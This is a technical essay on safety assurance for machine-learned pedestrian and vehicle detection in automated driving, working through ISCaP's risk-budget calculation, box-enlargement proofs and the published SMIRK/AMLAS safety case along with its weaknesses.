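If the detector misses a pedestrian 80 metres ahead in one frame, the car can still stop with 65 metres to spare, which is about 160 frames of travel. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car needs the whole distance to stop. After one missed frame it hits the person at 9 km/h, and after ten at 29 km/h. Most people survive the slower collision, but the fall can kill someone old or frail. In a table of test results, a miss at either distance counts as one false negative.

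*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that reflects an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could do. Such a score should rank detectors more sensibly than recall does, but developers still have to know which value is high enough, and the standards offer little help. According to *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the approach behind BMW's first Level 3 system, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptable risk down into component targets but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already done it.

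### From a limit on crashes to a limit on missed frames

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with two sample claims from an earlier template by Bloomfield and colleagues. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. The other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no argument linking the detector's 87% to the vehicle's crash rate.

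Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies that argument as a Goal Structuring Notation diagram in which nearly every claim is a limit on a probability. The top claim assumes that every other component works as designed, and limits the probability that the vehicle is in a crash caused by the detector's errors at a randomly chosen moment of driving. This limit, γ, comes from the safety case for the whole vehicle.

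Engineers then divide γ among the hazards like a budget:

γ ≥ γ_rest + γ₁ + γ₂ + …

Each numbered term belongs to one "hazardous misperception pattern", which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of detector errors that would cause a crash in it. An example is a left turn across traffic in which the detector misses the oncoming car in several frames. The term γ_rest covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating it from a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. But that catalogue describes human drivers' crashes, and a detector may well fail in situations that people handle easily.

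For each pattern, the limit is a product:

γᵢ ≥ crash rate × misperception rate × exposure

Exposure is how often the driving situation occurs. The misperception rate is how often the dangerous sequence of errors occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is how often the sequence then ends in a crash. A separate claim must establish that no other sequence of errors is dangerous in that situation.

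Only the misperception rate depends strongly on the detector, so the rest of the template focuses on it. Engineers split it by conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as rain or crowded scenes, and weight each condition's rate by how often the condition occurs. A final formula, the linking expression, converts the probability of a dangerous sequence into a miss rate for single frames, which developers can measure on labelled data. Only errors that matter in the situation count towards this rate.

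### The stopped car ahead

The case study uses PointPillars, a network that finds objects in lidar point clouds. The car drives at up to 40 km/h in a small city in clear summer daylight, and the detector processes ten frames a second. Salay and colleagues analyze a single hazard, a stopped car ahead.

Under the driving policy, the vehicle brakes gently (2.01 m/s²) from about 35 metres away and stops 4 metres short of the stopped car. If the detector loses the stopped car, the vehicle may accelerate as if the road were clear. According to a physical analysis combined with simulation, the worst point for this to happen is 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the vehicle has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and it needs nearly all of that distance to stop under emergency braking (2.86 m/s²).

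An interruption of 0.48 seconds lasts five frames. The tracking software keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames (nine plus five). A full braking manoeuvre lasts at most 55 frames. To be conservative, Salay and colleagues treat any 14 misses among 55 frames as dangerous, whether or not they are consecutive, and set the crash rate to 1.

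The detector was tested on frames with a car ahead, and a scene counted as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with allowance for sampling error (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
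| Share of all scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the shares gives a misperception rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous loss in 10,000 encounters. Salay and colleagues assume one stopped car every 500 metres. The vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 0.0022 and the limit for this hazard is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷.

That figure covers only a tenth of a second of driving. An hour has 36,000 such intervals, so the limit allows one crash in about 125 hours, or 5,000 kilometres. The true rate may be far lower, because several inputs are deliberately pessimistic, but nobody could justify releasing a car with this number. Salay and colleagues present it as a demonstration and name no acceptable value for γ.

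Almost 90% of the limit comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars there, because three misses in only 67 frames leave a wide margin of error. If the detector had missed the same 4.5% in 1,479 crowded frames, the limit for the whole hazard would fall to about a ninth of its value. Unlike a collection of test reports, the calculation shows which data would reduce the limit most. It can also expose a weak estimate. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation for the sampling error, which is poor with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation puts the miss rate in crowded scenes at up to 15%, not 11%, and raises the final limit more than tenfold.

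The same formula can also derive the detector's target from the vehicle's risk limit. Suppose the vehicle's safety case allows one dangerous loss in a million encounters. The detector may then miss the car in at most 5.4% of frames, including the allowance for sampling error. At 6.7%, the probability of a dangerous loss is more than ten times the limit. With this calculation, a developer can explain why the recall target is 94.6% and not 90%, which the specialists in the previous approach could not do from test results alone.

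### Where the deduction depends on data

Salay and colleagues follow John Rushby's (2015) principle that the steps inside a safety case should be deductive, so that the conclusion is certain if the premises are true. Under this principle, generalisation from data should occur only at the bottom, where evidence supports a claim directly. Most of ISCaP meets this standard because it uses the basic rules of probability to divide γ among hazards, factor each share into three rates and split the misperception rate by conditions.

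Data or engineering analysis supports the lowest-level claims, which cover how often stopped cars and crowded scenes occur, how many frames the detector misses, and whether the list of hazards is complete. The test frames also have to be representative. In the case study, they included moving cars as well as stopped ones, on the assumption that a car's motion makes no difference in a single frame.

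The linking expression is harder to classify because it is a theorem about 55 independent frames, but whether a detector's misses are independent depends on the detector and the road. The deduction therefore relies on an empirical assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If one stopped vehicle in a thousand is a type that the detector never recognises, perhaps a flatbed trailer with an odd load, these vehicles add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the miss rate per frame. Yet each of them causes at least 14 misses in a full braking manoeuvre, so the misperception rate is at least 0.001, ten times the calculated limit.

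Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that independence is appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, and propose separate linking expressions for the two groups. The hard part would be finding out how many unusual cars there are, because developers would first have to know what makes a car unusual for the detector.

BMW's framework includes a similar calculation for several sensors. In an invented example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the calculated probability that the car fails to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To support the same figure by testing the complete car, the developers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The hundredfold reduction in test encounters again depends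 on independence. If a shared cause makes two sensors miss the pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters, the failure probability is at least nine times the calculated value.

The margins for sampling error, too, are valid only if the frames are independent. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested PointPillars detectors on KITTI, the dataset used in the case study, and on the larger nuScenes dataset. They limited the share of wrong detections, not of misses, but the same sample-size question applies. For a limit of 1%, a developer needs roughly 300 independent units without an error to select a rejection threshold and 370 more to test it. Each condition needs its own units. The 3,769 KITTI frames they used came from 45 drives, and the nuScenes frames came from 150 scenes.

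Their test was conclusive in 168 of 240 cases when they counted every frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted whole recordings instead. All 5 used a looser limit of 10% that they had included only for exploration. Splitting the misperception rate by weather, distance and crowding is mathematically sound, but each split leaves fewer recordings to support each estimated rate.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied ISCaP to the same hazard with a camera detector, YOLOv5. They excluded two groups of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, one of them poorly visible city streets at night. Even so, their misperception rate was 0.23 and the final limit was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than 2,000 times that of the original study. They left a human safety expert to judge whether this is acceptable. The expert should refuse, since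 the bound would allow a crash in almost one encounter out of four. This result is a point in favor of the template, because a table of detection rates would not have made it so easy to refuse.

### A sharper metric for badly placed boxes

In the stopped-car study, Salay and colleagues assume that once the detector finds a car, everything else it reports about the car is correct. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) instead examines a case in which the detector finds a pedestrian but puts the box in slightly the wrong place.

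Intersection over union is the usual test of whether a predicted box matches the labelled one, but it can score a less safe box higher than a safer one. Suppose that the planner keeps no safety margin, never enters a predicted box and treats everything outside it as free road. Suppose also that a pedestrian's labelled box extends from x = 100 to x = 160 and from y = 50 to y = 200, in pixels, so it is 60 pixels wide and 150 high.

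Box A covers x = 104 to 144 and y = 60 to 200. It lies entirely inside the label, so the overlap is 40 × 140 = 5,600 of the label's 9,000 square pixels, a ratio of 0.62. With the common threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian counts as found. But a strip 16 pixels wide on the right of the label, perhaps containing a leading leg, lies outside the box, and the planner may steer the car through that space.

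Box B covers x = 70 to 190 and y = 40 to 210. It contains the whole label, but it is so large that the ratio is only 9,000 / 20,400, or 0.44. The test counts the pedestrian as missed, although a planner that avoids box B cannot hit the pedestrian.

Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the ratio with containment, counting a detection as safe if the predicted box completely contains the label. They add simple software after the network to enlarge every predicted box before it reaches the planner. Developers calculate how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow about its centre to contain its label, then use the largest factors. In Cheng and colleagues' example, these are 1.9 for the width and 1.2 for the height.

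The factors enlarge box A to x = 86 to 162 and y = 46 to 214, so it contains the label. But they also enlarge a perfectly placed box, from 60 pixels wide to 114. A person waiting on the pavement may then seem to be standing in the road, making the car brake for no reason. Cheng and colleagues don't quantify this drawback. The software also can't help if the detector misses the pedestrian altogether, because there is no box to enlarge.

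### What the machine-checked proof establishes

The goal of the argument, G1, is that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in every image from the operational design domain. The first version of the diagram supported G1 with two premises, E1 and E2. Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into logical formulas and tried to derive G1 in PVS, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The derivation failed until they added two more premises.

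| Premise | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Whatever holds for the network on all training images also holds throughout the domain | Data, and then only statistically |
| E2 | In every training image, the enlarged box covers the label | A direct check of the training set |
| E3 | In every training image, the label covers the actual pedestrian | An audit of the labels |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C | Geometry |

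The proof first combines E2, E3 and E4 to show that the enlarged box covers the real person in every training image. It then uses E1 to extend this result to the whole domain. PVS confirmed both steps.

E4 is trivial, but E3 is not. Annotators' labels can cut off hands, feet and bags, so an enlarged box that covers the label may still leave out part of the person. An engineer reading the diagram could easily have overlooked E3, because people tend to think of the label as the pedestrian. Once E3 is stated explicitly, someone has to inspect the labels to check it.

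The argument depends mostly on E1, and Cheng and colleagues call their version of it "extremely strong". Read literally, it is too strong, because the formula covers every possible property of an image, including belonging to the training set. All training images have that property, so E1 implies that every image in the domain does too, and the car could never meet a scene that it wasn't trained on. This doesn't invalidate the proof, which uses E1 for only one property, coverage by the enlarged box. A premise restricted to that property would be enough, but it would still generalise from training images to the road.

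A later theorem removes the training set from the choice of enlargement factor. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, proved that if intersection over union never falls below a value α, it is always sufficient to enlarge the box about its centre by

k = (2 − α) / α

and that no smaller factor works in every case. The worst case is a box that is flush with the label on one side and falls short on the other. If a prediction covers x = 100 to 136 at the full height of the label, the ratio is 0.6. Half its width is 18 pixels, and it must reach 42 pixels from its centre to get to x = 160, which requires a factor of 42/18, or 2.33. The formula gives the same value. The factor of 1.9 from the training images would stop at x = 152.

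At α = 0.5 the factor is 3, so every box becomes three times as wide. In a set of simulated street scenes, the worst-placed car needed a factor of only 2.26, and the average was 1.08. The boxes need less enlargement if the planner keeps its own distance from obstacles, but half a metre on each side only reduces the factor from 3 to 2.87, because the calculation has to allow for a long car standing sideways. Developers have to decide how much unnecessary braking they will accept to protect against box errors they have never observed.

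The theorem requires the overlap to stay above α on the road, instead of assuming that the worst error in training is also the worst on the road. Only data can support either premise. The proof therefore doesn't replace testing, but it narrows down what developers have to test. When they combine evidence, they can direct their tests at the premises that the conclusion depends on.

The failed first derivation also matters for methods that calculate confidence in a goal from confidence in the items below it. These methods use rules such as Dempster's, which pools degrees of belief from separate sources. G1 doesn't follow from E1 and E2 without E3, but a developer with full confidence in E1 and E2 might use such a rule to conclude that G1 is certain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated confidence is at most an upper bound until someone has checked the argument's logic.

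### Driving models without a separate detector

End-to-end systems pose the same problem for ISCaP and the enlarged boxes as they do for safety contracts, because without a separate detector there are no missed frames to count or boxes to enlarge.

The problem is less serious for some models than for others. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that "end-to-end" no longer means a network without internal structure. One influential model, UniAD, still has parts that detect and track objects, but they are trained to serve the final plan. A developer could set a recall target for the detection part, but the target would be relevant to safety only if the plan depended on those detections. Someone would have to test this, for instance by deleting a detected pedestrian and checking whether the path changes. Other models, such as World4Drive,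 learn to plan without labelled objects, so they have no obvious part to which a detection target could apply.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) respond by arguing about the behaviour of the whole system. They study SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera, follows instructions in ordinary language and comments on its own driving. They list nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection, and ask what a dangerous instruction would lead to in each. They also extend the usual hazard analysis to "safe events", the expected outcomes of harmless instructions.

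This analysis produces two reusable argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, one to support the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other to support the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second claim matters because a system that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first but never reach its destination.

These patterns address dangerous instructions but largely leave out perception failures. The instruction "reverse" is dangerous if someone is standing behind the car, and SimLingo can only judge that if it perceives the person. If it obeys and hits a pedestrian in the simulator, the test doesn't show whether it misjudged the instruction or failed to see the pedestrian. The safety case covers perception with one broad goal, that SimLingo processes the camera information properly, and Yu and colleagues set no target for it. They plan to extend the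 patterns to inconsistent perception and uncertainty.

The upper half of ISCaP would still work for such a model. Engineers can define the hazardous behaviour, such as half a second of acceleration 20 metres from a stopped car, estimate how often the situation occurs, and count how often the model behaves this way. But they can no longer take the shortcut of testing on single frames. Salay and colleagues obtained their limit of one dangerous loss in 10,000 encounters from about 1,550 labelled frames. To support the same limit by observing behaviour, a developer would need some 30,000 independent encounters without a failure (at 95% confidence). A simulator can produce that many, but the developer would also have to show that the model drives on real streets as it does in the simulator. More data is needed partly because this method does not assume that misses are independent, which was the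 least secure step in the original calculation.

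## SMIRK, a published assurance case for pedestrian emergency braking

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians, but only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. Its developers make no claim about real streets, so they don't have to show that their simulator results apply there. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, together with the code and 185 GB of labelled images. As far as they know, no one had done this before for a driver assistance system. Outsiders can therefore check each step of the argument from the hazard to the test result, and some of the steps don't hold.

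### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK only brakes, and the driver does everything else. It processes ten images a second in five steps:

1. The radar tracks an object ahead. If the car and the object would collide in less than four seconds at their present speeds, the software passes on the latest camera image.
2. A small version of the YOLOv5 detector, with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian in the image. It ignores boxes with a score below 0.448.
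3. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the contents of the box with the training data.
4. A set of simple rules removes physically impossible results, such as flying pedestrians.
5. If nothing speaks against a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It learns from the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly.

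SMIRK doesn't brake for objects that its monitor flags as anomalies, but leaves them to the driver. Other designs use such a monitor to slow the car when a scene looks unfamiliar. SMIRK's approach helps avoid braking for a traffic cone, but SMIRK also won't brake for a pedestrian it flags as an anomaly. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly in all later images.

The operational design domain is limited to a rural single-lane road with clear markings, in dry daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so they could finish the whole safety case, which was still large.

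### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages that run alongside development, and developers return to earlier stages when a test reveals a problem.

| Stage | What developers have to show | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
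| 1. Scoping | Which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the learned component | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the system and its domain |
| 2. Requirements | The component's own requirements capture those safety requirements | Formal inspection by the project partners |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Inspection, automated checks, log of how the images were made |
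| 4. Learning | The network and its training suit the requirements | Development log, internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The network meets the requirements on data its developers never used | Independent tests on images |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold in the complete system | Simulated drives, log of known errors |

Together the stages involve 34 artefacts, labelled A to HH. Borg and colleagues describe all 34 as safety evidence, which is a loose use of the term. Six are blank argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, six are the arguments that developers produce from them, and one is the network itself.

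The patterns distinguish the method from a checklist. Each stage ends with an argument that connects to the others. For example, the requirements argument ends in the claim that the network satisfies its safety requirements, and the verification argument starts from that claim and supports it with test results. A missing test result is visible as a gap in the diagram.

### From a missed pedestrian to the training images

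SMIRK's top requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Participants in a hazard workshop identified two ways it could violate this requirement. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something harmless, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking and rate as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to correct.

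The developers derived one requirement from each hazard. To prevent misses, the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away. To prevent ghost braking, it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement is risky because the monitor can only check whether an object resembles the training data, so it may reject a real pedestrian who does not.

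The developers could not test "all valid scenarios", so they added measurable limits. For example, the component may miss pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7% of images. They also added robustness requirements without numerical limits. One requires the component to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and it resulted from the formal inspection.

A table in the safety case links each requirement to the data it depends on. It links the 7% limit to the requirement that the images represent all types of pedestrian in the domain. The domain exists only in the simulator, so its only pedestrians are the simulator's eight figures: six adults in business or casual clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The developers ran each figure through 616 scripted scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, while the car stood still.

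Borg and colleagues then assigned each figure to only one dataset because the images are otherwise so similar. The training data contain two men and a woman, the internal test data another man and woman, and the verification data a woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker. This makes the verification a fairer test, but the network and the monitor learned from only three of the eight figures. The training data alone therefore do not meet the data requirement, although the full collection does.

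### Where the limits came from

SMIRK's developers took most of their requirements from a 2020 paper by Gauerhof and co-authors on detecting pedestrians at crossings. They kept the paper's rules for labels, which require every bounding box to contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% too large in any dimension. In the rules on completeness, they replaced the word "sufficient" with specific requirements, such as including pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

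The numerical limits have various origins:

- The 93% accuracy within 80 metres is from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance.
- An earlier paper on evaluating monitors inspired the limits on misses (7% within 50 metres) and on false positives (0.1% per image within 80 metres).
- The four-second rule comes from PeVi, an older research system, and the developers checked it against braking distances.
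- The team discussed the required overlap between predicted and true boxes and settled on the common value of 0.5.
- The score threshold of 0.448 is the value at which the detector produced 0.1% false positives per image on the developers' own validation images.

None of these limits is derived from a tolerable number of injuries. Borg and colleagues say they validated the 93% in a feasibility study and later in system tests. That shows SMIRK can reach the limit and works in the simulator when it does, but the figure still comes from a textbook example.

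AMLAS offers only partial help with setting a detection target. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain how a developer could derive one for stop signs. The developer would decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and count how many signs the car meets over that distance. The frame rate and the decision software then determine how many frames the detector has to get right. They arrive at 95% of frames within 80 metres but don't show the calculation. Salay and colleagues' calculation for a stopped car is an example of the kind needed.

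### What the independent verification found

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that did not help develop the network, tested it on 208,884 images. This independence is a clear improvement on the KI Absicherung workstreams, in which method developers helped judge their own measures. But the images come from 1,888 scripted scenarios and show only three people, so the number of independent observations is far smaller than 208,884.

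| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives, but with the monitor it meets all three limits. The verification team concluded that SMIRK satisfies every requirement.

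The monitor is more useful than the drop from 0.21% to 0.015% suggests. Nearly all the test images come from scenarios with pedestrians, and only 1,000 from scenarios in which a cube or a pyramid crosses the road. The published totals imply that the detector alone raised 456 false alarms in those 1,000 images. With the monitor it raised none. This improvement looks small in the rate per image because the false alarms are divided by the total number of images, most of which are pedestrian images. With another 200,000 pedestrian images in the test set, the detector alone might have passed.

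The cost of the monitor is also easy to overlook. It added 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 metres, where braking matters most. They are very unevenly distributed:

| Figure in the verification data | Misses, detector alone | Misses with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues label the last group "male pedestrians", but the construction worker is the only man in the verification data. The detector recognised him better than it did the other two, but the monitor then rejected him. This was probably because of his work clothes, since the men in the training data wear business or casual clothes, in which case the monitor worked as designed.

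The published tables don't give the construction worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but it can be estimated from them. All three pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the 87,012 images of pedestrians within 50 metres, or about 29,000. The monitor added 2,546 misses for the construction worker at that range, so his estimated miss rate is almost 9%, above the limit of 7%.

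Borg and colleagues don't mention this in the safety case. They call children the most troublesome group, mainly because the detector has difficulty finding a child more than 80 metres away. They show that the results for the child alone meet the limits, with a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. They did not publish the same check for the construction worker, although people who work on roads especially need an emergency braking system to detect them.

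The internal tests did not reveal the problem: the monitor added only 21 misses on the man and woman in that dataset. The problem appeared only in the verification data, which AMLAS requires developers to keep separate to catch what internal tests miss, but nobody acted on that evidence.

### Why each item could pass

The developers compared every result with its own limit, as Burton's condition for combining evidence requires. SMIRK shows that a component can meet such a condition even when one of its safety measures makes another hazard much worse. The measure increased misses within 50 metres almost eighteenfold, but the 7% limit was so loose that SMIRK still met it.

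The average also hid the result for the construction worker, as it would for the wheelchair users in the earlier example. The requirement to recognise people whatever their appearance was meant to prevent this, but it sets no numerical limit, so no result could formally violate it. If the developers had applied the 7% limit to each figure, the monitor would have failed.

A better argument would have compared the harm that the monitor prevents with the harm it causes. It removes 456 false alarms per 1,000 images from the scenarios with shapes, and adds about 14 misses per 1,000 images of pedestrians. Let s be the number of harmless objects that SMIRK encounters and p the number of pedestrians. If image rates are a fair guide to encounters, the monitor reduces harm when

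456 · s · (harm of a false alarm) > 14 · p · (harm of a miss).

If both errors were equally harmful, the monitor would be worthwhile unless pedestrians outnumbered harmless objects by more than about 33 to 1. The hazard analysis gives some reason to weight false alarms heavily, because the driver can't correct them. The monitor may therefore be justified overall, although not for someone dressed like the construction worker. But this conclusion depends on figures for s and p, which the safety case lacks because the simulator contains only the objects someone puts there.

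The developers could also change how the monitor responds to an unfamiliar object, for instance by having it warn the driver or brake gently. They could add people in work clothes to the training data, but then the construction worker could no longer serve as an unfamiliar pedestrian in tests, and the catalogue has only eight figures.

### Braking in 25 scenarios and two collisions

Stage 6 tests the whole system in motion. The developers defined 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and 13 with a harmless shape, then ran each again with all values changed at random by up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 pedestrian scenarios it always started to brake in the first image after the radar reported less than four seconds to a collision. In 20 of them the car stayed at least 12 metres from the pedestrian.

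Two of the 25 ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian was 15 metres away when the scenario started, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s (11 km/h) before hitting them. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s (58 km/h).

Both scenarios still count as passed, because the requirement is that SMIRK starts to brake, not that it avoids the collision. This is reasonable for the network, which can't do anything about a pedestrian who appears too late. The AMLAS argument explicitly assumes that the vehicle's safety requirements are correct and leaves it to the wider safety process to justify them.

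In the second collision, either the simulated radar or the brakes probably reacted late. With the delay and braking assumed in the mattress example, the car would have slowed to about 11 m/s. The test measured the delay only from the radar report, so it couldn't detect whether that report was late.

The scenarios also cover less than Borg and colleagues claim. They vary six attributes, such as appearance, walking direction and car speed, which allow 2,430 combinations. To limit the number of tests, Borg and colleagues used a tool meant to include every pair of values at least once, such as a child with a fast car. But six appearances and five walking directions form 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can't include them all. The construction worker, for example, appears in four scenarios but never stands still, never starts in the middle of the road and never meets a fast car.

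These four scenarios and their four random variants don't contradict the image results. If the monitor rejected the pedestrian in 9% of encounters, independently each time, there would still be a 47% chance (0.91⁸) that all eight runs succeed. The system tests show that the parts work together, but they are far too few to reliably detect a weakness of this size.

In the final argument, the test results support the claim that the network satisfies its requirements. The argument also depends on the claims that the verification data are sufficient for the domain and that the test platform resembles the one SMIRK runs on. The second of these is easy to support because both platforms are the same simulator. For the first, the diagram refers to the verification log, which explains the test strategy but contains no argument that three people are enough. An assessor could treat the construction worker's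 result as a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim.

### Two requirements that don't match their tests

One requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. At most 1% of sequences may therefore contain two or more misses, but the results tables use a limit of 3%.

The difference doesn't matter for the detector alone, because only 0.13% of sequences contain more than one miss. With the monitor, the share is 2.3%, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. Borg and colleagues don't explain the change, which may be a slip. Either way, SMIRK doesn't meet the requirement as written, so the statement that it meets all its requirements is wrong.

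The same result suggests that SMIRK's misses are not independent. With the monitor, SMIRK misses the pedestrian in 1.95% of images within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more. The measured share is six times higher. For the detector alone, the measured share is about 70 times higher than independence would imply. Salay and colleagues assumed independence for typical cars in their stopped-car study. Their detector and sensors differ from SMIRK's, but SMIRK's results suggest that this assumption should not be made without a test.

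The definition of a miss is also unclear. According to the paper, an image counts as a miss only if it contains a pedestrian and the detector draws no box at all. A box that overlaps too little with the true one counts as a false positive. Under this definition, a detector that found everyone but placed every box badly would have a miss rate of zero.

Judging by the published numbers, the developers don't seem to have counted this way. The pedestrian touches the edge of the picture in 1,031 verification images. On these, the detector alone has 866 hits and 165 misses, which add up to 1,031, yet the table also lists 22 false positives. If the detector draws at most one box per image, as the paper describes, the badly placed boxes must count as both false positives and misses. The reported miss rates would then be stricter than the definition. The verdict is the same either way, because with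 the monitor there are only 21 badly placed boxes within 50 metres.

The definition does affect what the false positives mean. With the monitor, all 23 false positives within 80 metres are detections of people with badly placed boxes. As Borg and colleagues point out, braking for these people would be correct, so false positives are a poor measure of ghost braking. They also found that even project members struggled with these terms, and they recommend internal training for any team that uses them.

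The accuracy figure has a similar flaw. It divides correct detections by all images within 80 metres, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. It therefore slightly understates SMIRK's accuracy, which is 98% on images that contain a pedestrian.

### Limits and lessons

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit is the simulator. They expect the requirements to transfer to a real car, but think the data and deployment stages would change the most. Only the clouds vary in the simulated scenes, and objects appear only if a script adds them. This especially weakens the negative examples, the images that teach the detector what is not a pedestrian. In early experiments, the detector confused people with simple shapes until the developers added images of cylinders to the training data. Borg and colleagues still don't know how best to specify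 negative examples for artificial data.

The radar is also simplified, with one signal for all pedestrians and another for all the shapes. Borg and colleagues admit that more realistic signals might have changed the results of the system tests.

At first the monitor examined the whole image, which worked for nightfall or heavy fog but not for shapes, because the background dominated the comparison. It worked better when the developers cropped the image to the detected object and stretched it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. At less than 10 metres the monitor still couldn't reliably separate cylinders from people, so they switched it off at that range. The safety case records this decision and the reason for it.

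Other difficulties were organisational. Companies were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can halt such a project. They removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what, which they acknowledge makes the case harder to audit.

RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the code, states that the safety case deliberately covers only the problems that machine learning adds. RISE assumes that the surrounding development process complies with ISO 26262 and that someone else has checked the external software tools. It also forbids using SMIRK in real vehicles.

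### AMLAS since SMIRK

AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* has since added 104 sequences with several pedestrians to the original 4,928 scenarios, so SMIRK could be tested beyond its single-pedestrian domain. However, a wider domain would need its own safety argument, and the policy of permanently rejecting an object depends on there being only one.

AMLAS is used well beyond cars. According to Paterson and colleagues, researchers have applied it to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, a wildfire alert system and a tool that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Guidance for the British defence sector and the National Health Service draws on it, as does ISO/PAS 8800. Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK case as independent evidence of the method's benefits and limitations, but they don't discuss the construction worker or the mismatched limits.

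Use of the cancer tool revealed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazard, so the team had to return to it. The 2025 version of AMLAS therefore emphasises the time after release, when developers should monitor both the component's performance and changes in its surroundings. It also requires a log of the assumptions behind the deployment and a test plan for the target hardware, which brings the number of artefacts to 36.

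Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify data requirements on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence stays valid during operation. The first two arose in SMIRK. Its developers borrowed the limits in their safety requirements from elsewhere, and although they required complete data, their training set included no one in work clothes.

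## Calculating a failure bound from tests, scope checks and data quality

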